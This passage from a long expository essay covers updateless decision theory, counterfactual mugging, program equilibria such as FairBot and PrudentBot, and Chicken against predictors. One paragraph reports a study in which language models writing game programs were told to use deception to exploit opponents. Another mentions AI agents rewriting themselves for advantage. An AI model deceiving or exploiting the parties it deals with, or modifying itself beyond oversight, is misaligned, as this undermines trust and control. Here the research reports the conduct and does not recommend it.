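The copy that sees a 1 considers what would follow if S returned A or B on input 1. Both outcomes also depend on what S returns on input 2, which this copy doesn't control. If its mathematical intuition gives the other copy an even chance of choosing each letter, A and B look equally good. If it instead predicts that two copies of one algorithm will give the same answer, A and B look equally bad. Either way, a fixed tie-breaking rule, such as alphabetical order, leads both copies to choose A.

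UDT 1.0 would succeed if its mathematical intuition already predicted that copy 1 would choose A and copy 2 would choose B, since each copy would then do best by making its predicted choice. The opposite prediction would work equally well, but the theory provides neither.

Dai's repair, UDT 1.1, is to choose the whole policy at once. The agent puts its input aside and considers every mapping f from inputs to outputs. It gives each mapping the value

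EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

where M(f, E) is now the probability that the world programs would run as E describes if the agent's algorithm implemented f. The agent finds the best mapping and only then looks at its input, X, and returns f(X).

| Output on 1 | Output on 2 | Total for both copies |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $20 |
| B | A | $20 |
| B | B | $0 |

Two mappings still tie for first place, but both copies now do the same calculation on the same four options before using their numbers, so any fixed tie-breaking rule leads them to the same mapping. If they choose the mapping in the second row, copy 1 returns A and copy 2 returns B.

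The wiki entry gives an example with a worse outcome than a tie. Someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent, and offers a choice of $10 or $20. The agent gets nothing if a simulation of it that sees the other side of the coin would have chosen differently. If the agent treats the two choices as independent and thinks there is less than one chance in three that it would ask for $20 on the other side, asking for $10 has the higher expected value whichever side it sees. It therefore asks for $10 on both sides, which confirms its belief that it was unlikely to ask for $20. This is a Nash equilibrium between the agent's two answers. Under UDT 1.1, the agent compares asking for $20 on both sides with asking for $10 on both, and chooses $20.

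A comment under Dai's 2009 post had already come close to this idea. It suggested that S should imagine its creator writing a table of the best output for every possible input, and return the entry for the input it had received. Another reader called this "pass the buck" decision theory. The table is a policy, and UDT 1.1 is a rule for filling it in, though nobody could follow the rule literally because there are too many possible tables. An agent that had received twenty yes-or-no observations would have about a million possible inputs, and with two possible acts for each, the number of mappings would be 2 to the power of about a million.

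Like Meacham's proposal, UDT 1.1 ranks complete strategies by the agent's initial probabilities. Meacham left a gap for evidential or causal theorists to fill. UDT 1.1 fills it with the term M(f, E), an estimate of what follows mathematically from the agent's algorithm being f. The agent's choice of policy can therefore bear on a forecast made before the agent existed.

In counterfactual mugging, Omega asks for money only on heads, so only one input matters. UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1 therefore lead to the same choice, which is to pay.

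### A commitment that nobody made

Nesov's agent could not have committed to paying beforehand, since she had never heard of Omega. If she follows UDT, she doesn't need to, because UDT itself recommends paying when Omega asks for the money.

She can do the whole calculation after the coin has landed and get the same result as she would have the day before, because she ranks the policies without using the outcome of the toss. She uses the outcome only to look up which act the best policy assigns to heads. According to the wiki entry, a UDT agent should behave as if it had made every commitment it would have wished to make, without having to think of each one beforehand.

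The UDT agent faces no penalty like the $1,000 in Nesov's contract. Omega's ability to work out what S does on heads takes its place. If Omega couldn't do this at all, a − b would be zero, and she would refuse to pay. Her policy is to pay only predictors whose forecasts track her decision well enough.

The wiki entry also considers what agents would do if someone did offer them a chance to commit. It assumes that Omega bases its prediction on a detailed scan of the agent, taken before the agent sees the coin.

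| When the agent can commit | CDT | EDT | UDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scan | Pay | Pay | Pay |
| After the scan, before seeing the coin | Refuse | Pay | Pay |
| After seeing heads | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |

A causal agent commits only before the scan, while her commitment can still affect what it shows. An evidential agent also commits after the scan if she takes her choice as good evidence of what it shows. She changes her mind when she sees heads because she then knows that she won't get the $10,000. Only her information has changed, not her preferences about money. UDT gives the same answer in every row because neither the scan nor the coin affects how the agent ranks policies.

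### The dispute over paying

The obvious objection to paying is that the agent already knows how the coin landed. Nesov himself wrote that paying seems absurd from her position, and he ruled out the easy reasons for doing it. The coin is deterministic, so even if reality contains many branches, it lands the same way in practically all of them. There is also no second meeting at which a reputation for paying could help. Someone who refuses can accept every figure in the table of averages and still object that half of the table describes something that didn't happen.

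One of Nesov's readers tried to make paying seem more natural. A company is selling $100 lottery tickets with a prize of $10,000, and only two tickets are left. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you, and it loses. When Bob asks for his $100, most people would probably feel they owed it to him, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. But other readers noted that Bob is a friend whose favours you might want again. It is also unclear whether he would have bought the ticket if you weren't going to pay him back. The example explains why a decent person might pay Bob, but that reason doesn't apply to Omega, because you don't owe Omega anything.

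Yudkowsky's argument from reflective consistency doesn't rely on such feelings. An agent who updates and expects more offers like Omega's will want to stop updating, so her way of deciding fails by its own standard. The wiki entry adds the practical worry that an inconsistent AI system has an incentive to modify itself, which is risky. But the argument only covers coins that Omega hasn't tossed yet. A causal agent who rewrites herself at seven o'clock makes an exception for forecasts already made. Likewise, an agent who has just seen heads can keep her $100 today and resolve to pay from tomorrow, which is the best plan available by her present probabilities.

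Other defenders of paying appeal to what the agent would have endorsed earlier. One asked his opponent to imagine Omega arriving and saying that the coin had come up on the other side, and that he would have received $10,000 if he had been willing to pay. He would then wish he were the sort of person who pays. Since either visit is equally likely beforehand, he should want to be that sort of person now, and when the occasion comes "you'd better bloody well do X", where X is paying. This argument is persuasive for anyone considering the problem before meeting Omega, when the coin could still land either way and the purpose of choosing a decision theory is to guide later acts.

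Nesov's agent never had that opportunity. She can still work out what she would have endorsed, but she may ask why an endorsement she never gave, and would have given only out of ignorance, should outweigh what she knows now. Telling her that payers do better on average won't help, because the average includes tails, and she disputes that tails should still count. But she also assumes what is in dispute when she says that only heads is real now, because this restates the practice of updating without defending it.

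A more direct defence of paying is that the agent may care about what happens in the world where the coin lands tails. Dai's formalism allows for this because its utility function covers the histories of all the world programs together. He also suggested that a general theory should treat every mathematical structure as something that might exist. On this view, paying Omega is like spending $100 so that someone else receives $10,000. The agent needn't care about that person as much as about herself, as long as she gives a dollar on tails more than one-hundredth of the weight of a dollar on heads. But if she gives it no weight, this defence offers her no reason to start doing so, and Nesov's deterministic coin makes it harder to say that the tails world contains anyone to care about.

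AlephNeil, in *What is Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory?* (2010), gets a similar result by redrawing the game. Omega's forecast becomes another decision by the same player, who can't tell whether she is answering Omega's request or determining its forecast. Paying is then the best choice even by ordinary reasoning. AlephNeil justifies this on the grounds that a person is no different in principle from an automaton that functions identically, and that all outcomes of a random event occur in parallel.

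The wiki entry mentions a narrower form of this idea, in which the agent thinks she might be a simulation that Omega is running. If she cares about the money of the person outside and puts the chance that she is simulated above 1 in 101, she will pay even if she is a causal agent. This lets her go on updating, but it works only if Omega predicts her choice by running something she could mistake for herself. If Omega instead proves a theorem about her code, there is no simulation that she could be.

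The objection is harder to defend in a symmetric version of the case. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and then pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Pays on both** | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| **Pays on heads only** | −$100 | $10,000 |
| **Pays on tails only** | $10,000 | −$100 |
| **Refuses on both** | $0 | $0 |

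An agent who updates, and who treats her two answers as independent, refuses on either side because paying can't affect her own reward. She ends up with nothing however the coin lands, while a UDT agent ends up with $9,900. The UDT agent is richer in the actual world, so the comparison doesn't depend on averaging over unreal possibilities. This is a serious problem for updating by the objector's own standard, but it doesn't show that she should pay in Nesov's case, where the payer who sees heads really is poorer. She could also still update and avoid the loss if she thought that her answers on the two sides were bound to match.

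Those who pay also face the problem of where the prior comes from. Another of Nesov's readers invented No-mega, a being that asks for nothing and gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Let p be the prior probability of meeting No-mega and 1 − p that of meeting Omega. A payer expects 4,950 × (1 − p) and a refuser expects 10,000 × p, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33, which means Omega has to be a little more than twice as likely as No-mega.

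UDT does not use observations to change the weights, so the agent cannot favor Omega on the grounds that it has appeared and No-mega has not, as some readers suggested. The question does not arise in Dai's program, which includes only Omega. An agent whose prior predates any evidence about either being has no obvious reason to think Omega more likely, and at even odds she expects $2,475 from paying and $5,000 from refusing. UDT recommends paying only if her prior dates from after she learned that Omega exists but before she learned how the coin landed.

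## The Prisoner's Dilemma between programs that read each other

Omega and the hitchhiker's driver respond to their predictions by a fixed rule, so the agent only has to work out what would happen under each of its policies. The problem is harder when the predictor is also choosing a policy and the agent can predict the predictor.

The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. The table below shows payoffs that Wei Dai used in August 2009, with Row's first in each cell.

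| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| **Row defects** | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

Row gets 1 more by defecting, whatever Column does, and the same is true of Column. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, even though both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

### A regress of conditions

Suppose Row can predict Column. If Row predicts that Column will cooperate whatever Row does, Row does best to defect and take the 6. Row has a reason to cooperate only if Column will cooperate when Row does and defect when Row doesn't. Column is in the same position, so Column's cooperation should depend on whether Row's cooperation depends on Column's, and so on without end.

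Yudkowsky described this regress in his 2009 post *Timeless Decision Theory* and had no general way to resolve it. His theory handles cases in which the other party's decision depends only on the agent's choice, but in the regress, each party's decision depends on how the other's decision depends on it.

Symmetry can justify cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma without either player having to work through the nested conditions. If both players know that they face the same problem and reason about it in the same way, each can expect the other to reach the same conclusion. That leaves only mutual cooperation, which gives each player 5, and mutual defection, which gives each 1. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces this argument to Anatol Rapoport in the 1960s and quotes a later comparison with two good students who must get the same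 answer to the same sum.

Two players with the same strategy can still act differently if the strategy is to randomize, as one of Yudkowsky's readers objected, but this makes no difference with these payoffs. If both cooperate independently with probability p, each averages 1 + 4p, so the best shared strategy is to cooperate every time. More seriously, the argument doesn't apply to players who have different options or reason differently.

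Conditional promises can also fail to determine an outcome. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) describes two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices fits both promises. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who each commit to matching the other's action could both cooperate or both defect. If one commits to matching and the other to doing the opposite, no pair of actions satisfies both commitments.

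Their remedy is to have each commitment respond to the other commitment, rather than to the action it produces. An advertisement must then specify a price for every advertisement the competitor might place. In their example, each spouse in a divorce can hire either a flexible or a tough lawyer. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else, so each spouse can safely hire one.

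### Cooperating with an exact copy

In a program game, each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing an action. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player could do better by submitting a different program. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in *Program Equilibrium* (2004), where he proposed a very short program for the Prisoner's Dilemma. It cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

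If both players submit this program, they get 5 each. If Column submits anything else, Row's program defects, and Column gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so the pair is an equilibrium. The program only compares its opponent's code with its own and never has to work out what the opponent will do, so there is no regress. The players submit their programs without seeing each other's, and the comparison comes afterwards, so neither player moves first.

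An agent that follows CDT would willingly submit such a program, because submitting it is a visible commitment, like throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of Chicken.

The equilibrium is also fragile. Barasz and colleagues call Tennenholtz's program CliqueBot, because it cooperates only with a clique of identical programs. Two versions that differ in some trivial detail of the code will defect against each other, even if their programmers had the same intention. Adding a list of approved programs helps a little, but someone has to work out in advance which programs belong on it.

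### Cooperating by proof

A more flexible program would predict what its opponent will do. It could try simulating the opponent, but if the opponent is also simulating it, neither simulation ever finishes.

Barasz and colleagues instead studied FairBot, a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Its proofs use the axioms of Peano arithmetic, a standard theory of the whole numbers in which one can express claims about programs and proofs by coding them as numbers. As long as those axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

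It is less obvious what happens when FairBot meets another FairBot. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so mutual defection looks as consistent as mutual cooperation. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, settles the matter. It states that if a formal system can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", it can also prove P itself. The argument works even if two people wrote their FairBots separately:

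1. Let A be the claim that the first program cooperates with the second, and B the claim that the second cooperates with the first.
2. The second program cooperates if it finds a proof of A, so a proof of A would make B true. Likewise, a proof of B would make A true. Both facts follow from the code, so the system can prove them.
3. A proof of "A and B" would yield a proof of A and a proof of B. By step 2, both claims would then be true.
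4. The system can therefore prove that if there is a proof of "A and B", then A and B are true.
5. By Löb's theorem, it can prove "A and B". Each program finds a proof that the other will cooperate, so both cooperate.

The argument relies mainly on Löb's theorem, which says that if a system can prove "if P is provable, then P", it can prove P. The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let L be the sentence "if L is provable, then P". If L is provable, the system can also prove that L is provable, and from these two it can prove P. By the theorem's assumption, P is then true. The system can carry out this reasoning, so it can prove "if L is provable, then P", which is L. It can then also prove that L is provable, and P follows.

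Without a limit, FairBot would search forever when no proof exists, so a practical version checks only proofs up to a fixed length. If the limit is high enough, two such programs still cooperate, by a bounded form of Löb's theorem.

The result depends on what the program does when it finds no proof. *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* describes a mirror image called RaifBot, which defects if it can prove that its opponent will defect and otherwise cooperates. Two RaifBots defect against each other, even though their rule sounds more generous. The proof uses the same five steps, with "cooperate" and "defect" exchanged.

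*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) analyzes what happens when bounded versions of these two programs meet. Swapping cooperation and defection turns each program into the other and every proof into another proof of the same length, so the programs must take opposite actions. Since FairBot never cooperates with a defector, it defects, while its more trusting opponent cooperates and gets the worst payoff.

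FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and so gets 5 where it could have had 6. Barasz and colleagues think this is a mistake. They argue that plenty of things treat us well whatever we do, and that nobody feels obliged to repay a cold virus for not mutating into something worse. Their PrudentBot cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against an unconditional defector. It cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but exploits the unconditional cooperator.

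PrudentBot makes the extra check using a stronger set of axioms, Peano arithmetic plus the assumption that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Proving that FairBot defects against an unconditional defector requires proving that FairBot's search for a proof fails, which can't be done in Peano arithmetic without that assumption.

No program does best against every possible opponent, because any program could face an opponent that defects against it and cooperates with every other program. Barasz and colleagues also caution that their results don't show that intelligent agents would cooperate in practice, since the programs have perfectly reliable access to each other's code and may need impossibly long computations.

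### A defector among cooperators

Unlike FairBot and CliqueBot, the players in Dai's game of August 2009 don't know which program they are playing. Omega has built two programs that run TDT and can't rewrite themselves. One values paperclips and the other staples, so neither values the other's success. You submit a third program, and the two fixed programs read its code. Omega then picks two of the three at random to play the Prisoner's Dilemma once, without telling either which opponent it has.

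Suppose you submit a program that runs CDT and therefore defects. If Omega picks one of the fixed programs, that program is equally likely to face yours or the other fixed program, which will make the same choice as it does.

| Choice of the fixed programs | Against each other | Against your defector | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| **Defect** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The fixed programs cooperate because 2.5 is more than 1, and your defector earns 6 whenever it plays. If you had submitted a TDT program, all three would have cooperated and yours would have earned 5. Submitting the defector is therefore the better choice, whichever of the two theories you follow. Dai added that a TDT agent that had to play in person and could rewrite itself would turn itself into a defector if the stakes were large enough. He took this to show that TDT fails by its own standard.

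The defector profits because the fixed programs can't tell when they are facing it. If they could, they would cooperate with each other and defect against it, and it would earn 1. The number of defectors that can profit this way is also limited, because the fixed programs cooperate only while their chance of meeting each other is above one in five. With three submitted defectors, cooperating is worth 1.25, so they would still cooperate, but a fourth would lower that value to 1, the same as defecting. Yudkowsky made a related point when he asked how the two TDT programs came to exist, other than by Omega's decree, if the sensible thing is always to submit a defector.

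He also replied that the game fell outside the class of problems for which he had claimed TDT was consistent, because the fixed programs respond to how your program makes its decision. More interestingly, he suggested that the fixed programs might defect whenever you submit a defector, to discourage you from submitting one. A defector would then earn 1 and a TDT program 5, so you would submit the TDT program.

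The threat to punish defectors has the same structure as the incumbent's threat of a price war. Once you have submitted a defector, punishing you reduces each fixed program's average from 2.5 to 1, so the policy benefits the fixed programs only if it deters enough people. If submitters who foresee the punishment send a TDT program and all others send a defector, the policy is better for the fixed programs when more than three in eight submitters foresee it.

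Dai takes your submission as given and calculates how the fixed programs should respond. In Yudkowsky's reply, you take their policy as given and choose your submission accordingly. You know their design and they know your program's, so knowledge alone doesn't determine who should respond to whom. Yudkowsky called the question of who acts first an open problem, and Dai suggested settling it by determining which side can simulate the other.

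### Enforcing an outcome and selecting one

Programs that read each other can enforce many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. Tennenholtz proved that a program equilibrium can give the players any payoffs they could get by playing the game, with or without independent randomization, as long as each player gets at least its minimax payoff. The minimax payoff is the most a player can secure when the others try to minimize its payoff, and it is 1 in Dai's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

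To enforce an outcome, all players submit the same program text, which lists each player's agreed action and a punishment for anyone who submits something else. If the texts match, each program takes its player's agreed action. If one player's text differs, the other programs hold that player to its minimax payoff. Game theorists call this kind of result a folk theorem, after a similar one for repeated games, in which players punish a deviation in later rounds. Here the game has only one round, so the programs punish the deviation in that round.

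Some of the outcomes that programs can enforce are very unequal:

| Agreed actions | Row's average | Column's average |
|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 5 | 5 |
| **Row cooperates, Column cooperates 40% of the time** | 2 | 5.6 |
| **Column cooperates, Row cooperates 40% of the time** | 5.6 | 2 |
| **Both defect** | 1 | 1 |

In each case, a player who submits a different program gets at most 1, so neither player gains by breaking the agreement. If Column has submitted the program for the outcome that gives Row 2 and Column 5.6, Row can only accept 2 or get at most 1, even if Row dislikes the split.

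Kalai and colleagues extended the theorem for two players to outcomes that require the players to coordinate their randomizing. In one of their games, each player can fight or relinquish. They get 2 each if both fight and nothing if both relinquish, while a lone fighter gets 10 and the other player gets nothing. If the players randomize independently and fight equally often, they can average at most 3.125 each. A joint lottery that gives each an equal chance of being the lone fighter raises the average to 5 each. Kalai and colleagues show how the players' commitment devices can run such a lottery between them. Each player can also decline to commit and play the original game.

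*Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* gives similar results for programs whose payoffs shrink as they use more computing time, and *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* does so for players who have private information and can reveal it conditionally. All of these theorems describe which outcomes the players could enforce if they had settled on one, but they don't establish which one the players should settle on.

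The difference matters when two players write their programs separately. If Row submits the text for mutual cooperation and Column submits the text that gives Column 5.6, the texts don't match, so each program punishes the other and both players get 1. Schelling's two bargainers have the same problem when their letters cross in the post.

Proof search makes it easier for programs to recognize a partner, but it doesn't determine what they should agree on. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that, in other games, programs like FairBot create a coordination or bargaining problem and don't show how to solve it. *In Strategic Time* reaches a similar conclusion. Several outcomes may each come true if both programs can prove them, so whoever writes the proof search has to rank the outcomes it should look for. Two programmers may well rank them differently. Proposals known as safe Pareto improvements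 aim to reduce the harm from such a clash, but they don't remove the disagreement.

UDT doesn't supply the ranking either, because which policy is best depends on what the agent's prior says about the other player's program.

### Letting programs compete

Competition might also select the programs, with successful ones becoming more common over time. Duclaux and colleagues tested this with eight programs, including bounded versions of FairBot and RaifBot, an unconditional cooperator and an unconditional defector. Each program got 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. If only one defected, it got 3 and the other lost 1.

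The equilibria fell into three groups. In one, the programs always cooperated, and in another they always defected. The third contained a single symmetric equilibrium, in which players randomized among three programs. Both players cooperated 11 times in 18, and each earned 1.5 on average. Duclaux and colleagues then simulated populations in which programs met at random and those that earned more than average grew as a share of the population. Every population they sampled ended in full cooperation, even though mutual defection was also an equilibrium.

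In some populations only the FairBot program survived, but in most it survived alongside the unconditional cooperator and a version of tit for tat. These three earn the same against one another, so competition between them doesn't favour any of them. The FairBot program is the most robust of the three, since none of the other seven programs can earn more by entering a population of only FairBots. Other sets of programs gave similar results, although with a set of ten only 97.5 per cent of populations reached full cooperation.

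The programs can cooperate without fully identifying their opponents. In a second experiment, each program received a signal that removed only part of its uncertainty, and it cooperated if it assigned a high enough probability to facing an opponent with which it would cooperate. When the required probability was 50 per cent, full cooperation became possible once signals about the opponent's behaviour removed 14 per cent of the uncertainty. When it was 80 per cent, the signals had to remove 48 per cent. Every simulated population reached full cooperation at or above these levels, and none did below them. Programs that required certainty needed complete information.

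This is good evidence that competition can favour cooperation over defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It is much weaker evidence about how players would choose among different ways of sharing the gains. Each of the eight programs returns either "cooperate" or "defect" and never randomizes, so none could demand an arrangement like the one that gives Column 5.6 and Row 2. The process also takes many rounds of trial and error, which two players who meet only once don't have.

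Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models write the programs. In each of ten rounds, a model could look at its opponent's previous program before writing a new one, which then played ten turns of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Some models were told to maximize their payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to use deception where it helped. The deceptive models tried to exploit their opponents most often, but they didn't score much better than those opponents. The models told to avoid deception relied heavily on countermeasures and were the main ones to imitate their opponents directly.

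The instructions therefore strongly affected which strategies appeared. This fits the view that a preference among outcomes has to come from outside the game. But each program played ten turns against the same opponent, so some of the cooperation may have come from ordinary reciprocity rather than from reading code.

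## Chicken against an opponent who can predict you

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two programs that can read each other may both gain from it, because both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In Chicken, the players' interests conflict more. A driver gets 4 only if the other swerves and gets 1, so each driver wants the other to be the one who responds.

### A logical order of decisions

Yudkowsky and Dai discussed this in August 2009, in the comments on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. Yudkowsky called "who acts first" an open problem. Dai replied that when agents predict each other, backward induction can't use the order of their decisions in time and needs a logical order instead, meaning the order in which the decisions depend on one another.

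Dai suggested finding this order by asking who can simulate whom. For him, A can simulate B if A has trustworthy information about B's source code and either enough computing power to run it or enough intelligence to analyze it by reliable shortcuts. If A can simulate B but B can't simulate A, B decides first. A then has to take B's decision as given, while B can treat A's decision as depending on B's.

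Yudkowsky called B's position moving "logically first" and used Chicken to show why an agent would want it. Suppose Column can simulate Row but not vice versa. With the payoffs used earlier, Column does best by doing the opposite of whatever it predicts Row will do.

| Row's decision | Column's best response | Row's payoff | Column's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | Go straight | 1 | 4 |
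| **Go straight** | Swerve | 4 | 1 |

Row therefore goes straight and gets 4, without throwing away its steering wheel or sending Column a message. Column swerves only because it predicts that Row won't.

Row only needs to know that Column forecasts well and then does whatever is best given the forecast, without working out Column's reasoning in detail. The forecasts don't have to be very accurate. If they are right with probability r, Row averages 4r by going straight and 3 − 2r by swerving, so going straight is better whenever r is above one half. At 60 per cent accuracy, Row averages 2.4 by going straight and 1.8 by swerving.

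This calculation treats the forecast as depending on Row's decision, as TDT and UDT do. CDT treats the forecast as already fixed, so Row's best act depends on what it believes Column has foreseen. If Row thinks Column has foreseen it going straight, it expects Column to swerve, so it goes straight. If Row thinks Column has foreseen it swerving, it expects Column to go straight, so it swerves. Either belief is self-confirming, so a Row that follows CDT could end up with either 4 or 1.

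### Brams's paradox of omniscience

In *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves* (1983), the political scientist Steven Brams had already studied games between an ordinary person and a being who knows in advance what the person will do. If they play Chicken and the person goes straight, the being foresees it and has to swerve. Brams called this the paradox of omniscience.

There are 78 structurally different two-player games in which each player has two options and ranks the four outcomes without ties. According to Brams, Chicken is one of six in which the being's omniscience gives the person her best outcome and the being a worse one. In these games, neither player has a dominant strategy (one that is best whatever the other does) that would lead to this outcome anyway. In two further games, the person beats the being but gets only her second-best outcome. Both would prefer another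 outcome, but they can't reach it if the being is omniscient and the person knows it.

The paradox arises only if the person knows that the being can predict her. If she thinks she is playing an ordinary driver, she may well swerve, and the being will foresee that and take the payoff of 4. The "always" in the title of Gizmodo's *Why an omniscient foe will always lose a game of chicken* is therefore too strong. An omniscient driver loses to someone who knows he is omniscient and expects him to act on what he foresees.

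Brams thought the being could escape the paradox under different rules. In his theory of moves, the players' initial choices only set a starting point, and they can then take turns switching strategies. A player who looks several moves ahead may stay in a good position because switching would lead to countermoves, so in Chicken both drivers could keep swerving and get 3 each. Jordan (2023), in *Game theory and omniscience*, argues that the paradox has no resolution in normal games, where each player chooses a strategy once. Jordan seems to be right about drivers, because nobody can make a countermove after a crash. Brams's rules better fit disputes between states, which can often back down after a first confrontation.

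Dai's proposal applies the same idea without requiring either agent to be omniscient, because the order of decisions depends only on which agent can simulate the other.

### The weaker reasoner's advantage

The result is awkward for anyone who thinks reasoning well should help an agent get what it wants. Row wins because it can't predict Column, or at least because Column knows it can't. Dai asked Yudkowsky why his theory led to "stupid winners".

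Yudkowsky wasn't convinced that it did. One of the main intuitions behind his theory was that more computing power, knowledge or self-control should never harm a rational agent. The agent can always use less of its computing power, or follow the strategy it would have used without the extra knowledge. He took an agent's wish to be weaker as a sign that its way of deciding is inconsistent.

The principle is sound for an agent choosing alone, but it may not hold when others respond to what the agent can do. Column can decide not to simulate Row, but Row can't check this, since it can't simulate Column. If Row still expects Column to foresee its decision, it still goes straight. Column would be better off without the ability to predict, just as a driver in Chicken can be better off without a steering wheel, but that ability is harder to discard. Dai added that a TDT agent's opponents might also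 decide to compute less if they reason similarly.

Dai also described a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player's ability to simulate the other harms both. The players move one after the other and reason similarly but not identically. While the second player is unsure what the first will do, it can treat its own decision as linked to the first player's, which gives it a reason to cooperate. But if it has enough computing power to simulate the first player exactly, it knows the first player's move, and defecting earns it 1 more. The first player expects this and defects too, so each gets 1 instead of 5.

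One reader asked how the first player could expect this if it can't simulate the second. It would have to rely on general reasoning about how a stronger opponent behaves, and another commenter pointed out that you can often prove things about a program without running it. Dai thought the second player might do better by aiming for less accuracy. But UDT gives it no way to choose this, because UDT doesn't optimize the "mathematical intuition" that determines whether to run the simulation. Dai added the case to his list of unsolved problems.

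Yudkowsky replied that computing power was irrelevant. The calculations in such simple cases are tiny, and an agent too weak to do them can't use TDT at all. He saw the agents as competing over whose decision depends on whose, and thought it would be odd for them to compete at being stupid. This is a good reason not to measure logical order by processor speed. However, Row doesn't need to use TDT to win at Chicken, because a one-line program that tells it to go straight would do just as well.

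Yudkowsky compared such opponents to a piece of cardboard with a move written on it. "An authorless piece of cardboard genuinely does go logically first", he wrote, but it can't adapt to any other problem. The case is different if somebody wrote "straight" on the card and put it in the driver's seat because she expected Column to swerve. Her decision depends on how she thinks Column will respond, so Column has a reason to consider what kind of response would have led her to write something else. Another commenter added that a strategist who disguises herself as a simple program makes real simple programs less believable, so the disguise becomes less effective as more agents try it.

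The distinction between a card with an author and one without helps Column only if Column can tell them apart. If there is no author, refusing to swerve leaves Column with 0 instead of 1.

Yudkowsky also argued that if both players want to move logically first, probably neither will. He concluded that the solution wouldn't involve a fixed order of decisions, and a follow-up comment suggested that the players might randomize, as they can in simultaneous Chicken, for an average payoff of 2 each. The argument is plausible when the two drivers can predict each other equally well, but weaker when only one can predict the other. Both drivers still want to go first, but only the predictable driver has an opponent who can foresee its decision.

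### When it is better to respond

Yudkowsky had asked for examples in which moving second isn't a disadvantage, and other commenters gave some. In war, a general who knows the enemy's plan while keeping his own secret has an advantage. He may also benefit from reaching a hill before the enemy, but that advantage comes from acting earlier in time. When a buyer and a seller are both unsure what something is worth, each may prefer the other to name a price first.

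Dai's example was rock-paper-scissors. If Column foresees rock, it plays paper, and it can beat any other choice the same way. If a win scores 1 point and a loss scores −1, a player whose choices Column can predict loses a point every round, while one who picks at random averages 0.

Whether an agent benefits from being predictable depends on how the predictor's best response affects it. In Chicken, if Column predicts that Row will go straight, Column's best response is to swerve, which is what Row wants. In rock-paper-scissors, Column's best response to any choice is to beat it. An agent therefore has reason to make itself easy to predict in Chicken and hard to predict in rock-paper-scissors.

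Yudkowsky proposed a tournament to test what happens in rock-paper-scissors when neither side has more computing power. Each program can read the other's code, has 100 million steps to choose a move, and has no random number generator. A program that runs out of steps loses 2 points. One suggested solution was for a program to apply a scrambling function repeatedly to some starting number until its steps have almost run out, then use the result to pick a move. An opponent with the same number of steps would have to spend all of them repeating the calculation, so neither program can predict the other, and the game is in effect simultaneous.

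Yudkowsky objected to counting rock-paper-scissors as a case where the predictor moves second. The predictor could adopt the strategy "paper if you play rock, scissors if you play paper, rock if you play scissors" and, by choosing it, be said to move logically first. Dai replied that this strategy works only for a player who can predict the other. But Yudkowsky's description points to an ambiguity in logical order. The predictor's act depends on its opponent's act, yet the opponent may take the predictor's policy as given and choose an act based on how the predictor would respond.

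### A predictor that chooses a policy

So far, Column has done whatever is best given its forecast. In discussing threats, Yudkowsky pointed out that an agent can choose to respond differently. If Column can foresee whether Row will swerve, it has four possible policies. Each cell lists Row's payoff first.

| Column's policy | Row swerves | Row goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Do the opposite of what it foresees** | 1, 4 | 4, 1 |
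| **Do the same as it foresees** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Always swerve** | 3, 3 | 4, 1 |
| **Always go straight** | 1, 4 | 0, 0 |

Three combinations are Nash equilibria without randomizing:

- Row goes straight and Column does the opposite of what it foresees, for 4 and 1.
- Row goes straight and Column always swerves, also for 4 and 1.
- Row swerves and Column always goes straight, for 1 and 4.

The policy "go straight if I foresee that you will" changes the result if Row takes it as given. Suppose Column, the predictor, also swerves when it foresees Row swerving, so it always copies Row. Row then gets 3 by swerving and 0 by going straight, so it swerves, and both get 3. This isn't an equilibrium, because Column could get 4 by going straight when it foresees Row swerving. If Column makes that change, it always goes straight. Row still prefers to swerve, since 1 is better than 0, and Column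 gets 4, its best outcome, with a policy that doesn't use its forecasts.

Column can make Row swerve without being certain to go straight. Suppose Column goes straight whenever it foresees Row swerving, and with probability s when it foresees Row going straight. Row gets 1 by swerving and averages 4(1 − s) by going straight, so it swerves if s is above three quarters. If Column instead swerves when it foresees Row swerving, they get 3 each, and s only has to be above one quarter.

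Subgame perfection would rule out the equilibrium in which Column always goes straight, for the same reason that it rules out the incumbent's price war. If Column foresees Row going straight, carrying out its policy lowers its payoff by 1. But under UDT, Column judges the policy by its prior, so its choice depends on which kinds of opponents it expects.

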